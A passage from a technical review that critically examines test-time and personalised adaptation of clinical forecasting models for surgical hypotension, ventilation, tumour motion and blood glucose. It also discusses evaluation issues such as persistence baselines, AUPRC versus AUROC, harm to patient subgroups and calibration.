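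TimesFM and UniTS had both learned from many kinds of time series before they met any surgical data. The researchers tested each in its original form and after fine-tuning on the VitalDB training patients. The models forecast pressure over the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes, and a fixed rule turns the forecast curve into a prediction of whether hypotension will occur. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

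F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three horizons.

| Model and sampling interval | Original | Original, adapted | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, 2 seconds | 62.40 | 64.10 | 64.20 | 64.83 |
| TimesFM, 30 seconds | 64.17 | 64.90 | 65.80 | 66.07 |
| UniTS, 2 seconds | 49.66 | 54.53 | 64.60 | 65.73 |
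| UniTS, 30 seconds | 52.23 | 57.30 | 63.83 | 65.57 |

Adaptation improves the score in every row, but the improvement is 63% to 77% smaller if the model has already been fine-tuned. For UniTS at two seconds, adaptation adds 4.87 points to the original model and 1.13 to the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning alone adds 14.94 points, so a hospital would get much better results from fine-tuning the model once than from adapting the original to every patient. Much of the apparent benefit of adaptation therefore comes from starting with a model that has not learned how blood pressure behaves during surgery.

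A weak starting model leaves more room for improvement, but it doesn't lead to a better final result. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes adding random noise to image models' parameters before adapting them. In most cases, the models that started weaker also ended up with lower accuracy.

The standard methods gained almost nothing after fine-tuning. For TimesFM at two seconds, the original test-time training scored 64.00 and its successor, TTT++, scored 64.10, both slightly below the unadapted model's 64.20. Their largest gain in any row was 0.11. CSA-TTA did better, but its gain of 0.63 in the same setting meant the average pressure error fell only from 6.03 to 5.94 mmHg.

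The largest gain comes from a second hospital, where the researchers tested on 130 cases with one reading a minute and filled the bank with 910 others. Adaptation raised the F1 of the original UniTS by 7.7 points, from 56.10 to 63.80, and that of TimesFM by only 1.37, from 70.23 to 71.60. The gains in VitalDB were smaller when compared against fine-tuned models, but Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune either model on the 910 cases, so that comparison is missing here.

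Some of the 7.7 points could also come from a badly placed alarm threshold. The unadapted UniTS had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 44%, so it raised too few alarms for a good F1. Lowering the threshold might have raised recall without any adaptation. But it wouldn't have improved the pressure forecasts, whose mean absolute error fell from 6.45 to 6.30 mmHg with adaptation.

### Own history, random patients and similar patients

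Li and colleagues also varied the data used for the updates. The next table gives their results for TimesFM at 30 seconds. The row for random bank segments is instead an average over the three horizons, and its updates presumably also used the patient's own history.

| Data used for adaptation | F1, original | Recall, original | F1, fine-tuned | Recall, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17 | 58.87 | 65.80 | 62.67 |
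| Random other patients only | 63.93 | 58.73 | 65.73 | 62.13 |
| Own history only | 64.47 | 58.67 | 65.90 | 62.17 |
| Own history and random bank segments | 64.53 | 58.93 | 65.90 | 62.03 |
| Own history and similar bank segments | 64.90 | 59.27 | 66.07 | 62.33 |

Training on random patients is slightly worse than not adapting, so the benefit doesn't come simply from extra training on surgical data. Similar segments are better than random ones by 0.37 points without fine-tuning and 0.17 with it, which suggests that similarity helps a little. Lee and Hauskrecht's subpopulation model lacked this kind of check.

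The paper's evidence for the rare-event problem is weaker than its argument suggests. Adapting only to the patient's own history lowers recall, as the argument predicts, but by just 0.2 points without fine-tuning and 0.5 points with it, and F1 still rises. After fine-tuning, even the full method has lower recall than the unadapted model. At two-second sampling, the full method does raise recall, from 64.93 to 65.99, which means it catches about one more of every hundred hypotensive samples.

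Differences this small could depend on which patients happened to be in the test group. The group contains about 215 cases, and most of the positive examples probably come from about 40 of them, those with hypotension in at least a fifth of their samples. The paper's text describes a single random split, but one table reports results over five. In that table the unadapted model has the same recall every time, with a standard deviation of zero, which would be nearly impossible with different test patients. The five runs therefore probably repeat the adaptation on one split, so their spread doesn't show how much the result would vary between groups of patients. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used few splits and recommend repeated splits with paired statistical tests.

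### What the current pressure already shows

The experiments also lack a persistence baseline, which assumes pressure will stay at its current value, even though current pressure is a strong predictor of hypotension. *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension* (Chaari, Winski and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network with a simple threshold on current pressure. In two groups of VitalDB patients, the network's AUROC was 0.803 and 0.806, and the threshold's was 0.785 and 0.798.

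*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) used the same database to forecast how far and for how long blood pressure would fall below 65 mmHg in the next 15 minutes. Giving every patient the same forecast produced a loss of 4.46. Using only the latest minute's pressure reduced the loss to 2.54, and adding age, sex and 30 minutes of history reduced it to 2.20. The latest pressure alone accounted for 85% of the total improvement.

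Chaari and colleagues exclude moments when the patient is already hypotensive, and so does *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026). Li and colleagues don't mention such an exclusion. If their test includes patients whose pressure is already at 60, some of the correct predictions are of low pressure that staff can already see on the monitor. The scores would then be a poor measure of how well adaptation predicts new drops.

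### Update time and unusual patients

One pass over the adaptation data takes an average of 1.7 seconds for UniTS and 6.6 seconds for TimesFM. A fine-tuned model needs one pass per update and an original model needs three, so the original TimesFM takes about 20 seconds to update. In that time, a monitor that samples every two seconds records ten more readings. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* describes benchmarks in which data keep arriving while the model updates. Under these conditions, simple, fast methods can beat more sophisticated ones.

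Twenty seconds is acceptable for one patient when the forecast covers at least five minutes. But if 20 operating rooms took turns on the same hardware, a full round would take almost seven minutes, which is longer than the shortest forecast. Fine-tuning first would cut the round to just over two minutes.

CSA-TTA also needs the bank to contain data from a similar patient. It always retrieves the three nearest segments, even when they are very different from the current patient's data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has no fallback when this happens. A system could skip adaptation when the nearest segments are too different. *AutoAdapt* (2026) describes a comparable safeguard for adapting clinical models to small groups of new patients. It keeps a default procedure unless the patients' data support another.

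### Adapting to a hospital instead of a patient

*Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) also uses test-time training, but to try to correct for differences between hospitals in patients, clinical practice and record systems. Its method, AdaTTT, forecasts whether an intensive-care patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. It takes five gradient steps on the current patient's record and restores the original parameters before the next prediction. It doesn't compare its earlier forecasts for the patient with what happened, so it doesn't adjust when they have been too high or too low.

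AdaTTT masks the inputs that matter most for the ventilation forecast, such as breathing rate, more often than others, so the update concentrates on them. A second term in the loss keeps the patient's summary near four typical summaries from the training hospital, so that a few odd measurements don't pull the model too far.

Lu and Nemati trained the model on 24,943 intensive-care stays at one hospital, Site A. They tested it on later patients from Site A, patients from Site B, and a sample from MIMIC-IV.

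| AUROC | No adaptation | Standard test-time training | AdaTTT with random masking | AdaTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, later patients | 0.8401 | 0.8255 | 0.8245 | 0.8502 |
| Site B | 0.8375 | 0.8281 | 0.8260 | 0.8410 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.7528 | 0.7645 | 0.7421 | 0.7717 |

With random masking as the auxiliary task, adaptation makes the forecasts worse at every site, so the choice of task matters a great deal. At each of Sites A and B, seven of the eight existing adaptation methods compared did worse than no adaptation. On MIMIC-IV, where the unadapted model was weakest, five of the eight helped. AdaTTT also gains most there, which fits the expectation that adaptation is most useful when new patients differ from those in training. But it gains more at Site A, the training hospital, than at Site B, which goes against that expectation.

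Lu and Nemati support their design with an upper bound on the lowest error rate achievable after adaptation. Under their assumptions, that rate is at most half of H(Yₘ | Yₛ), the uncertainty in bits about the main outcome once the auxiliary answer is known. The bound shows why the two tasks should be related, but it guarantees little for a rare outcome. At Site B, 5.5% of stays involve ventilation, so the uncertainty is 0.31 bits before the auxiliary answer is known. If that answer carried no information about ventilation, the bound would be 15%, while always predicting "no ventilation" is wrong only 5.5% of the time. It would have to remove nearly two thirds of the uncertainty to lower the bound to 5.5%.

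The Brier score also improved at all three sites, for example from 0.089 to 0.086 at Site A. However, predicting the average risk of 5.7% for every patient at Site A would score better, at about 0.053. If Lu and Nemati calculated the score once per stay, the forecasts were poorly calibrated both before and after adaptation.

They also tried carrying the updates over from one patient to the next. On MIMIC-IV and at Site B, performance improved at first and then worsened as the model processed more patients, probably because small errors in the updates accumulated. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, similarly found that only one method, which reset the model at every step, was robust to the choice of settings. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) argues that updates specific to one patient, or kept over time,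 require stronger evidence than corrections shared across related cases.

### An update inside the network

In *MedTS-TTT*, the update is part of the network's ordinary calculation. Chen, Gui and Luo (2026), in *MedTS-TTT*, use it to diagnose brain and heart conditions from EEG and ECG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain and heart. Each layer contains a small matrix W that starts from the same learned values for every recording. The layer computes two sets of numbers from the signal, K and V, and takes one gradient step on W to reduce

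½ · ‖LN(K · W) − (V − K)‖²,

where LN rescales its input to a standard range. It then uses the updated W to process the recording. The target, V − K, comes from the signal itself, so the update needs no diagnosis.

The network also performs this step during training, which adjusts the other parameters so that the step helps with the diagnosis. Ordinary test-time training lacks this safeguard, so its auxiliary task can improve while the main one gets worse. The procedure is the same for every recording, so a hospital could validate it once, as it would a fixed model.

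Chen and colleagues tested the network on four public data sets, using only people absent from the training data. Average accuracy was 75.18%, 0.90 points above the best of nine other models, and the network processed about 8,700 signal segments per second. Removing the adaptive part lowered accuracy by 5.04 points. The researchers attribute that drop to the loss of adaptation, but removing the adaptive part also took a trained component out of every layer. Retraining the same network with W fixed would separate the two effects.

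## Breathing and blood glucose: when one person supplies much data

Breathing and blood glucose are easier cases for a personal model than low blood pressure during surgery, because the events that matter come more often. A lung tumour crosses the edge of the radiation beam with every breath, and a person with diabetes who wears a glucose sensor for eight weeks will have low glucose dozens of times.

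### Thirty seconds of breathing

Tumours in the liver and lung move by a centimetre or more as the patient breathes. Gating helps spare the healthy tissue around them by turning the radiation beam on only while the tumour is within a set range. Some machines follow the tumour with a built-in MRI scanner, but taking the image, locating the tumour and switching the beam takes about half a second. The system therefore has to forecast where the tumour will be by then.

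Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online prediction for respiratory movement compensation*, made such forecasts for 21 patients with liver cancer and 10 with lung cancer, using five images a second for 5 to 8 minutes. Their model forecasts the position 0.6 seconds ahead as a weighted sum of the last 15 positions, which cover 3 seconds:

ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₅x₁₅

The weights β are fitted to one patient. The adaptive version first fits them to 30 seconds of images, then refits them as new images arrive. Each refit takes about a millisecond. Gating accuracy is the share of the session in which the beam is correctly on or off.

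| Model | Data before the first forecast | Liver | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive linear | 30 seconds | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Fixed linear | over 4 minutes | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Best recurrent network | over 4 minutes | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Without a forecast, the beam would switch half a second late twice in every breath. An average breath in the liver group lasts 4.6 seconds, so the accuracy would be only about 78%.

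The adaptive linear model keeps learning throughout the session, so its tie with the fixed one doesn't mean that 30 seconds of breathing contain as much information as four minutes. When Li and colleagues varied the length of the starting period, the adaptive model reached 98% with 14 seconds of data, or three to four breaths, while the fixed one levelled off at 32 seconds. By 80 seconds there was no difference between them. Updating therefore mainly shortens the wait before treatment can start.

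This short start is enough because the model has only 15 weights and 150 images to fit them. On the fifth night, by contrast, the intensive-care network had four labels for 513 parameters per event type. Shrinkage, which was very useful in the lung-function model, did not improve this model when it had four minutes of data.

The study doesn't include a model trained on many patients. The recurrent networks also learned from only four minutes of one patient's data, so their lower accuracy may only mean that they need more data. A pooled model might reach 98% within the first few breaths, which would make a personal one unnecessary. The tests also used positions that a radiologist had outlined by hand, so they leave out the errors of automatic tracking.

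### Blood glucose and the persistence baseline

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and have to inject it or use a pump. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a glucose level below 70 mg/dL, which can lead to coma or death. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A forecast 30 or 60 minutes ahead gives the person time to eat or lets the pump cut the dose in time.

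*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared the persistence baseline with pooled models on a collection of public data sets, using root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, persistence had an RMSE of 26.28 mg/dL and the best pooled network had 19.95 mg/dL, an improvement of 24%. Extending the trend of the last 15 minutes in a straight line was worse than persistence, with an RMSE of 30.60 mg/dL.

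Some test patients had earlier data in the training set and others were new. The pooled models were slightly more accurate for the patients with earlier data, but so was persistence, which involves no training. Adding a person's past data to a very large pool therefore seems to do little to personalise a model.

### Pooled, personal or fine-tuned

A glucose model can learn from many people, from one person alone, or from many people first and then from one. Most studies compare only two of these options.

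Manchanda, Zeng and Lo (2025), in *Data-Efficiency with Comparable Accuracy*, compared personal and pooled training on 25 people, testing on the last fifth of each person's record. The personal networks had an average RMSE of 22.52, which was 10% higher than the pooled network's 20.50, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers still call the accuracy comparable because about the same share of forecasts fell in the clinically accurate zone (84% for personal and 85% for pooled). The pooled network was trained on each person's own earlier data as well as data from the 24 other people.

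Neumann, Zghal and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven personalized approach to predict blood glucose levels*, trained networks for 79 people with four weeks of data each, both on the person's data alone and by fine-tuning a pooled network. Fine-tuning gave the best results for most people. Even with the best model for each person, the RMSE at 30 minutes ranged from 10.48 to 32.31, and they found no simple explanation for why some people's glucose was so much harder to predict.

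Forecast error can vary more between people than between training methods. *Personalised Blood Glucose Time Series Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes* lists results for two people under four training schemes. At 30 minutes, one person's RMSE ranged from 20.90 to 21.68 across the schemes, and the other's from 17.98 to 18.02.

The remaining comparison, between a pooled network and the same network after fine-tuning, is the most relevant to online adaptation. In *Tailoring Adverse Event Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, Rigamonti, Barbato and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on OhioT1DM, the field's usual test data, which cover 12 people for about eight weeks each. They trained a recurrent network on 11 people, tested it on the twelfth, and then fine-tuned it on an average of 27 days of that person's data. They repeated the experiment on 17 people from a second data set, DiaTrend.

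| RMSE (mg/dL) | Pooled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM, 30 minutes | 14.05 | 14.15 |
| OhioT1DM, 60 minutes | 27.99 | 19.39 |
| DiaTrend, 30 minutes | 15.19 | 14.88 |
| DiaTrend, 60 minutes | 30.89 | 21.59 |

Fine-tuning barely changes the error at 30 minutes but cuts it by about 30% at 60 minutes. There are two reasons to doubt the larger gain.

The split between training and test data may have given the fine-tuned network an unfair advantage. Rigamonti and colleagues gave both parts of each person's data the same share of high and low readings, but they don't describe separating the parts in time. Their sample counts suggest that a new window starts at nearly every reading, so neighbouring windows are almost identical. If they assigned windows at random, with 64% going to training, about 98% of test windows would have a training window starting within ten minutes. The fine-tuned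 network would then have trained on near-copies of most test windows, while the pooled network would have had no data from that person.

The pooled network was also weak. Adding insulin and meal data to its glucose input raised its error at 60 minutes from 25.20 to 27.99, but lowered the fine-tuned network's error from 22.27 to 19.39. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) offers a plausible explanation: the same insulin dose can have very different effects in different people. But in the much larger MetaboNet collection, insulin and meal data improved the pooled networks. Eleven people are probably too few for a network to learn how responses to insulin vary, so fine-tuning may have helped partly because the pool was small.

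Physiological models, which use equations to describe how glucose and insulin move through the body, show a similar pattern. In *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026), fitting six parameters to each person reduced the RMSE at 30 minutes from 45.91 to 19.54. This reduction is less impressive given that persistence achieved 26.28 in MetaboNet. The two results come from different people, but the population version of the model was probably worse than persistence.

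Errors from different papers are hard to compare even when the data are the same. On OhioT1DM, *Personalized blood glucose prediction in type 1 diabetes* reports an RMSE of 24.89 at 30 minutes for a network trained to adapt quickly to new people, a 19.3% improvement over a standard recurrent network. Rigamonti and colleagues' pooled network had an RMSE of 14.05, but they may have averaged over all the forecasts from 5 to 30 minutes. If errors grow steadily with time, that average would be about a third smaller than the error at 30 minutes.

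### How many days of data?

In *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM*, Shen and Kleinberg (2025) trained a network on one person's first week of readings and then updated it weekly, unless the new week's readings didn't differ significantly from the previous week's. Skipping those updates saved about a fifth of the training time without loss of accuracy. The table shows the RMSE on the day after each update.

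| Weeks of data | People | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 20.15 | 28.04 |
| 3 | 126 | 18.92 | 25.62 |
| 7 | 126 | 15.61 | 22.46 |
| 20 | 105 | 12.81 | 18.25 |
| 50 | 67 | 9.25 | 14.72 |
| 80 | 39 | 8.31 | 13.38 |

The first seven weeks are the most informative because they cover the same 126 people. Over those weeks, the error at 30 minutes falls by 23%. After that the group shrinks, and people who share 80 weeks of data may have steadier glucose than those who don't. The errors are probably too low, since training seems to have stopped when the error on that same next day stopped improving, and in real use that day's data wouldn't be available yet.

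People with more variable glucose needed a longer initial training period. When it was extended from two days to seven, their average RMSE fell from 12.64 to 10.62, while the average for people with steadier glucose hardly changed, from 10.85 to 10.45.

For each new user, Shen and Kleinberg started with whichever of 20 networks worked best on that user's first day, then updated it daily. Each of the 20 had been trained on more than 1,000 days of data from one person. At first, this was more accurate than starting from scratch, but both approaches eventually reached the same error. The early advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the 20 people whose data trained the networks were also among the 126 test users, and the method as described could have given them their own networks.

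*PMB-NN* (2026) combines a neural network with physiological equations and reports errors for shorter periods of personal data. The median absolute error at 30 minutes was 27.17 mg/dL with one day of data, 18.29 with 15 days and 16.24 with the full record. Ranking people by baseline glucose gave similar results with 15 days of data and with the full record (a correlation of 0.93), but the correlations for the other personal coefficients, such as insulin sensitivity, were only 0.49 to 0.75. The lung-function model also learned a patient's level sooner than the trend.

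Two weeks therefore seem to provide much of the benefit, although accuracy can keep improving for months.

### Low glucose

Low readings make up only about 3% of OhioT1DM. Fine-tuning the pooled network of Rigamonti and colleagues raised the share of low readings it caught from 71% to 76% at 30 minutes ahead and from 29% to 72% at 60 minutes. The possible overlap between training and test data affects these results too. Rigamonti and colleagues also don't report false alarms, which matter because a model can catch more lows simply by forecasting lower values.

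Cinar, Onwuchekwa and Maleshkova (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Hypoglycemia Classification Across Multiple Prediction Horizons*, found much less benefit in the same 12 people. Their network estimates the time until the next episode of low blood glucose. They fine-tuned it on half of each person's data and tested the original and fine-tuned versions on a separate 30%.

| Time before the low | Recall, pooled | Recall, fine-tuned | Precision, pooled | Precision, fine-tuned |
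|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 minutes | 68% | 72% | 39% | 40% |
| 15–30 minutes | 49% | 50% | 16% | 15% |
| 30–60 minutes | 29% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| 1–2 hours | 25% | 21% | 13% | 12% |

This test is stricter because it counts a warning in the neighbouring time band as a miss. Even so, if fine-tuning really more than doubled the detection of lows an hour ahead, we would expect some improvement at 30 to 60 minutes.

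The results vary widely between people, which the averages don't show. For one person, recall in the last 15 minutes rose from 53% to 78%, and for another it fell from 60% to 56%. But each person's test data contain at most a few dozen lows, so a handful of episodes could account for much of the change.

Jeffries and colleagues found that, for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead, straight-line extrapolation was the most accurate method at the lowest glucose levels, although it was the worst overall. None of the OhioT1DM comparisons of pooled and fine-tuned networks includes straight-line extrapolation, so they don't establish that fine-tuning is more accurate than extrapolation when glucose is low.

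### How intensive care differs

The next table compares the amount of data per person. The intensive-care column uses Lee and Hauskrecht's patients and daily windows.

| | Breathing | Glucose (OhioT1DM) | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 5–8 minutes | about 8 weeks | 2–20 days |
| Observations per person | about 1,600–2,400 images | 11,444–15,295 readings | 2–20 windows |
| Outcomes per person | about 140–280 beam switches | 136–1,173 low readings | 0.02 windows with insulin in a five-day stay |
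| Speed of change | a breath every 3–5 seconds | meals act for 3–4 hours | treatment changes from day to day |

Counting low-glucose readings overstates the evidence, because one low can last for many readings. Each person had roughly 25 to 100 separate lows, judging by the number of readings that Cinar and colleagues labelled as 5 to 15 minutes before one. That is still far more than an intensive-care patient has of almost any new complication. An intensive-care window records hundreds of event types but gives only one yes or no for each.

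Repetition matters as much as the number of observations. A breathing model gets about a hundred examples of the same movement in a session, and a glucose model gets data from eight weeks of meals and nights. But an intensive-care patient usually goes through an illness once, and the treatment may change before the model has learned the previous pattern.

The glucose studies agree that a shared starting point helps when personal data are limited, and that more personal data improve a personal model. They differ on how much fine-tuning adds to a good pooled model, particularly for low glucose. Manchanda and colleagues write that other studies consistently favour personal models over general ones, but one example they cite, Shen and Kleinberg's reduction in RMSE from 14.55 to 10.23, compares two ways of training a personal model. Shen and Kleinberg trained the competing models on each person's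 own data too.

Breathing offers the strongest case for a purely personal model because a few seconds supply enough data to fit 15 weights, but the breathing study did not test a pooled alternative. For glucose, a model trained only on four weeks of one person's data usually did not beat a fine-tuned pooled network. In *PMB-NN*, a model given only one day of personal data (up to 288 readings) typically had an error 41% higher than with the full record. Many patients leave intensive care before a model that works in daily windows has more than two observations.

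## What it takes to show that adaptation is reliable

An adapted model can look good or bad by luck after two or three observations, so its published scores mean little without a careful test. The table compares three systems that change a network's parameters for each hospital patient: Lee and Hauskrecht's intensive-care event model (the 2021 and 2023 versions); Li and colleagues' CSA-TTA, which forecasts low blood pressure during surgery; and Lu and Nemati's AdaTTT, which forecasts the need for a ventilator.

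| Requirement | Intensive-care events | Low blood pressure | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test patients | Yes, 20% of 5,137 | Yes, 10% of 2,150 | Later admissions and other hospitals |
| Persistence baseline | No | No | No |
| Calibration | No | No | Brier score only |
| Results per patient | No, only by event type and day | Two example cases | One example case |
| Outside hospital | No | One, 130 cases | Two |
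| Repeated splits | No | Few at most | No, 20 runs on the same patients |

Among the models of continuous measurements, Cheng and colleagues compared MedGP with persistence, but Liu left it out of the blood-test experiments.

### A constant guess for each person

A personal model can beat a population model simply by learning what is normal for each person. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, tested this on 15 students and 31 members of a university community who had reported their mood for at least 30 days. The models used phone location data to predict whether each person was stressed or happy that day. The baseline used no phone data and always predicted that person's most common answer.

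| Task | Constant guess, error | Personal model, error |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, students | 29.19% | 29.09% |
| Happiness, community | 16.51% | 18.67% |
| Stress, community | 25.17% | 23.35% |

None of these differences is a statistically significant improvement. In three further tasks, which involved predicting the level of stress or happiness, the constant guess had the smaller error every time. Yet the personal models clearly beat the population models, so they would have looked successful in a paper that reported only that comparison. DeMasi and colleagues found that about 77% of similar studies made no comparison with a personal baseline.

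One proposed measure is the "user lift", which is the error of a person's own baseline minus the model's error for that person. A permutation test then checks whether the average lift is above zero. In the study that proposed user lift, the baseline had a small advantage because it used each person's whole record, including the day to be predicted. In a hospital test, the baseline should use only earlier days.

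The best simple predictor also varies between data sets. In *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, a user's last known value was best in four of seven mobile-health data sets, and the user's past average was best in the other three. A fair test therefore needs to compare the adaptive model with both. Leaving one out risks what *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* calls "weak comparator" bias, in which a new method looks good because its competitors are poor or missing.

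For hospital events, copying today's window serves as the last known value. The past average needs some shrinkage, because an event that hasn't happened in three days isn't impossible. One option is

(k + m · p) / (n + m),

where k is the number of days with the event, n the number of days so far, p the rate among past patients, and m a weight chosen on past patients. With p at 0.02 and m at 5, a patient who had insulin on two of three days gets a forecast of 0.26, and one who had none gets 0.01.

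A stronger baseline would be a logistic regression with three inputs: the population model's score, whether the event happened today, and this personal rate. It has few parameters and doesn't need updating at the bedside. If nightly gradient steps can't beat it, a hospital has no reason to run them.

### What AUPRC rewards

Lee and Hauskrecht report only AUPRC because, they say, it gives a more accurate assessment when events are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC.

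Take each patient who has the event and use her score as the alarm threshold. Let FPR be the share of event-free patients at or above that threshold, and let S be the share of all patients at or above it. Averaging over the patients who have the event gives

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − P(no event) · average of (FPR / S).

False alarms affect the two scores differently because of the division by S. S is small near the top of the ranking, so a false alarm there lowers AUPRC much more than one further down.

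If a model ranks ten patients by risk and the two who will deteriorate come second and tenth, AUROC is 44 and AUPRC is 35 on a scale of 0 to 100. Moving the second-ranked patient to first raises AUROC to 50 and AUPRC to 60. Moving the tenth-ranked patient to ninth also raises AUROC to 50, but raises AUPRC only to 36. A hospital that most fears missing a patient would care about the one at the bottom, but improving her forecast barely changes AUPRC.

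This preference can also favour some groups of patients over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that most improved either overall AUPRC or overall AUROC. Choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the higher-rate group. In the more realistic version, where each change reshuffled many patients at once, it lowered AUROC in the lower-rate group. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. Results on four real data sets were mixed where the groups had similar rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more as the gap widened.

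In intensive care, patients who have already had a drug are more likely to be given it than patients who haven't. Tuning an adaptive model by its overall AUPRC will therefore tend to improve forecasts of repeated events, where self-adaptation already does best, and may worsen forecasts of new ones.

The belief that AUPRC suits rare events is widespread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

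"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends AUROC for comparing models when the use is still unknown, when missed cases do serious harm, or when several groups must benefit. It recommends AUPRC when false alarms are the main concern and fairness between groups isn't at stake. Hospital alarms don't fit neatly into either category, because both misses and false alarms do harm. If a ward can respond to ten alarms a day, the most useful figures are precision and recall at that rate.

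### When the average improves and a fifth of patients lose

Personalisation can lower the average error while making forecasts worse for some of the people it is meant to help. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea. Adding age and sex to a model reduced its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The model made one fixed adjustment for each sex and another for each age band, so it couldn't represent a risk that depends on the combination of the two.

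The researchers then tested this kind of model on six clinical data sets. They report that in four of the six, at least one group had a significantly higher error than with a generic model, although the counts in their results table give five. In an audit of a model that predicts death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race cut the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men.

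These models personalise by group and don't update on an individual patient's data, so the results don't show how often online adaptation does harm. But the same check is easy to apply to online adaptation. Suriyakumar and colleagues have to train a generic model for their comparison, whereas an adaptive system already contains one, the population model. Researchers only need to run the adapted and population models on every test patient.

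In this invented example, 80 of 100 patients are stable and 20 deteriorate. The figures are average errors in forecasting blood pressure, in mmHg.

| | 80 stable patients | 20 deteriorating patients | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Adapted model | 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

Adaptation lowers the average error by 9% and the median patient's error by 1.5 mmHg. The improvement would be significant (p ≈ 0.01) under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Li and colleagues suggest for future comparisons. But forecasts are now a third worse for a fifth of patients, the ones in most danger, and none of these statistics shows it.

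Pooling all forecasts makes the problem even harder to see. If each stable patient contributes ten forecasts and each deteriorating patient three, the pooled error falls from 6.2 to 5.0, an apparent improvement of 19%.

The distribution of per-patient changes in error shows the harm. Here error rises for 20% of patients, and the 90th percentile of the change is an increase of 3 mmHg. Separate results for deteriorating patients would also show the harm.

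However, measured changes for individual patients are noisy over short stays. Suppose adaptation lowers every patient's expected daily loss by 0.04, but the daily difference in loss between the adapted and shared models has a standard deviation of 0.2. After five days, about a third of patients would still appear worse off by chance. Counting these patients therefore doesn't prove harm. Researchers can define the patient groups in advance, or check whether patients who do worse with adaptation on odd-numbered days also tend to do worse on even-numbered days.

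### Probabilities after a gradient step

An update that raises some risk forecasts and lowers others can destroy calibration even if the original model was perfect. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of an event every day, regardless of what happened the day before. The population model forecasts 0.10 for everyone. After one day, a gradient step shifts the log-odds by 0.77, the size calculated earlier for the intensive-care network. The 100 patients who had the event now get a forecast of 0.19 and the other 900 get 0.05, although the true risk is still 0.10 for all of them.

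The adapted forecasts add up to about 64 events for the next day, but 100 will happen. The true risk is 10% both for patients with a forecast of 19% and for those with a forecast of 5%.

Two numbers make such errors visible. The ratio of observed to expected events should be 1 and is 1.6 here. The calibration slope is b in the regression

log-odds of the event = a + b · log-odds of the forecast.

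A slope of 1 (with a at 0) means the forecasts are as spread out as they should be, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. In this example the slope is 0, because the adapted forecasts differ even though the true risks are the same. Both numbers should be calculated separately for each day of the stay, since the updates use more data as the stay goes on.

There is little clinical evidence on this. Lu and Nemati report the Brier score, which combines calibration with the ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. At Site B, all eight existing adaptation methods had a worse score than the unadapted model. At Site A, seven did and one tied. One method, CoTTA, ranked patients slightly better at Site B, raising AUROC from 0.8375 to 0.8381, but its probabilities were less accurate overall, with the Brier score worsening from 0.089 to 0.091.

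AdaTTT improves the Brier score by only 0.003 to 0.005, and the reported errors on its scores are 0.02 to 0.04. If those errors are on the same scale as the scores, the differences between methods could be noise.

### Intervals that adjust to past misses

For a measurement such as blood pressure, a model can give a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 8 mmHg of the truth, the next range is the forecast plus or minus roughly 8 mmHg. This works if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. That assumption fails when a patient's condition is changing.

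Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width as outcomes arrive:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

The target miss rate is α, for example 0.1. The rate used to build today's interval is αₜ, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. After a miss, αₜ falls and the next interval gets wider, while after a hit the next interval gets slightly narrower.

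The method has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Over T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

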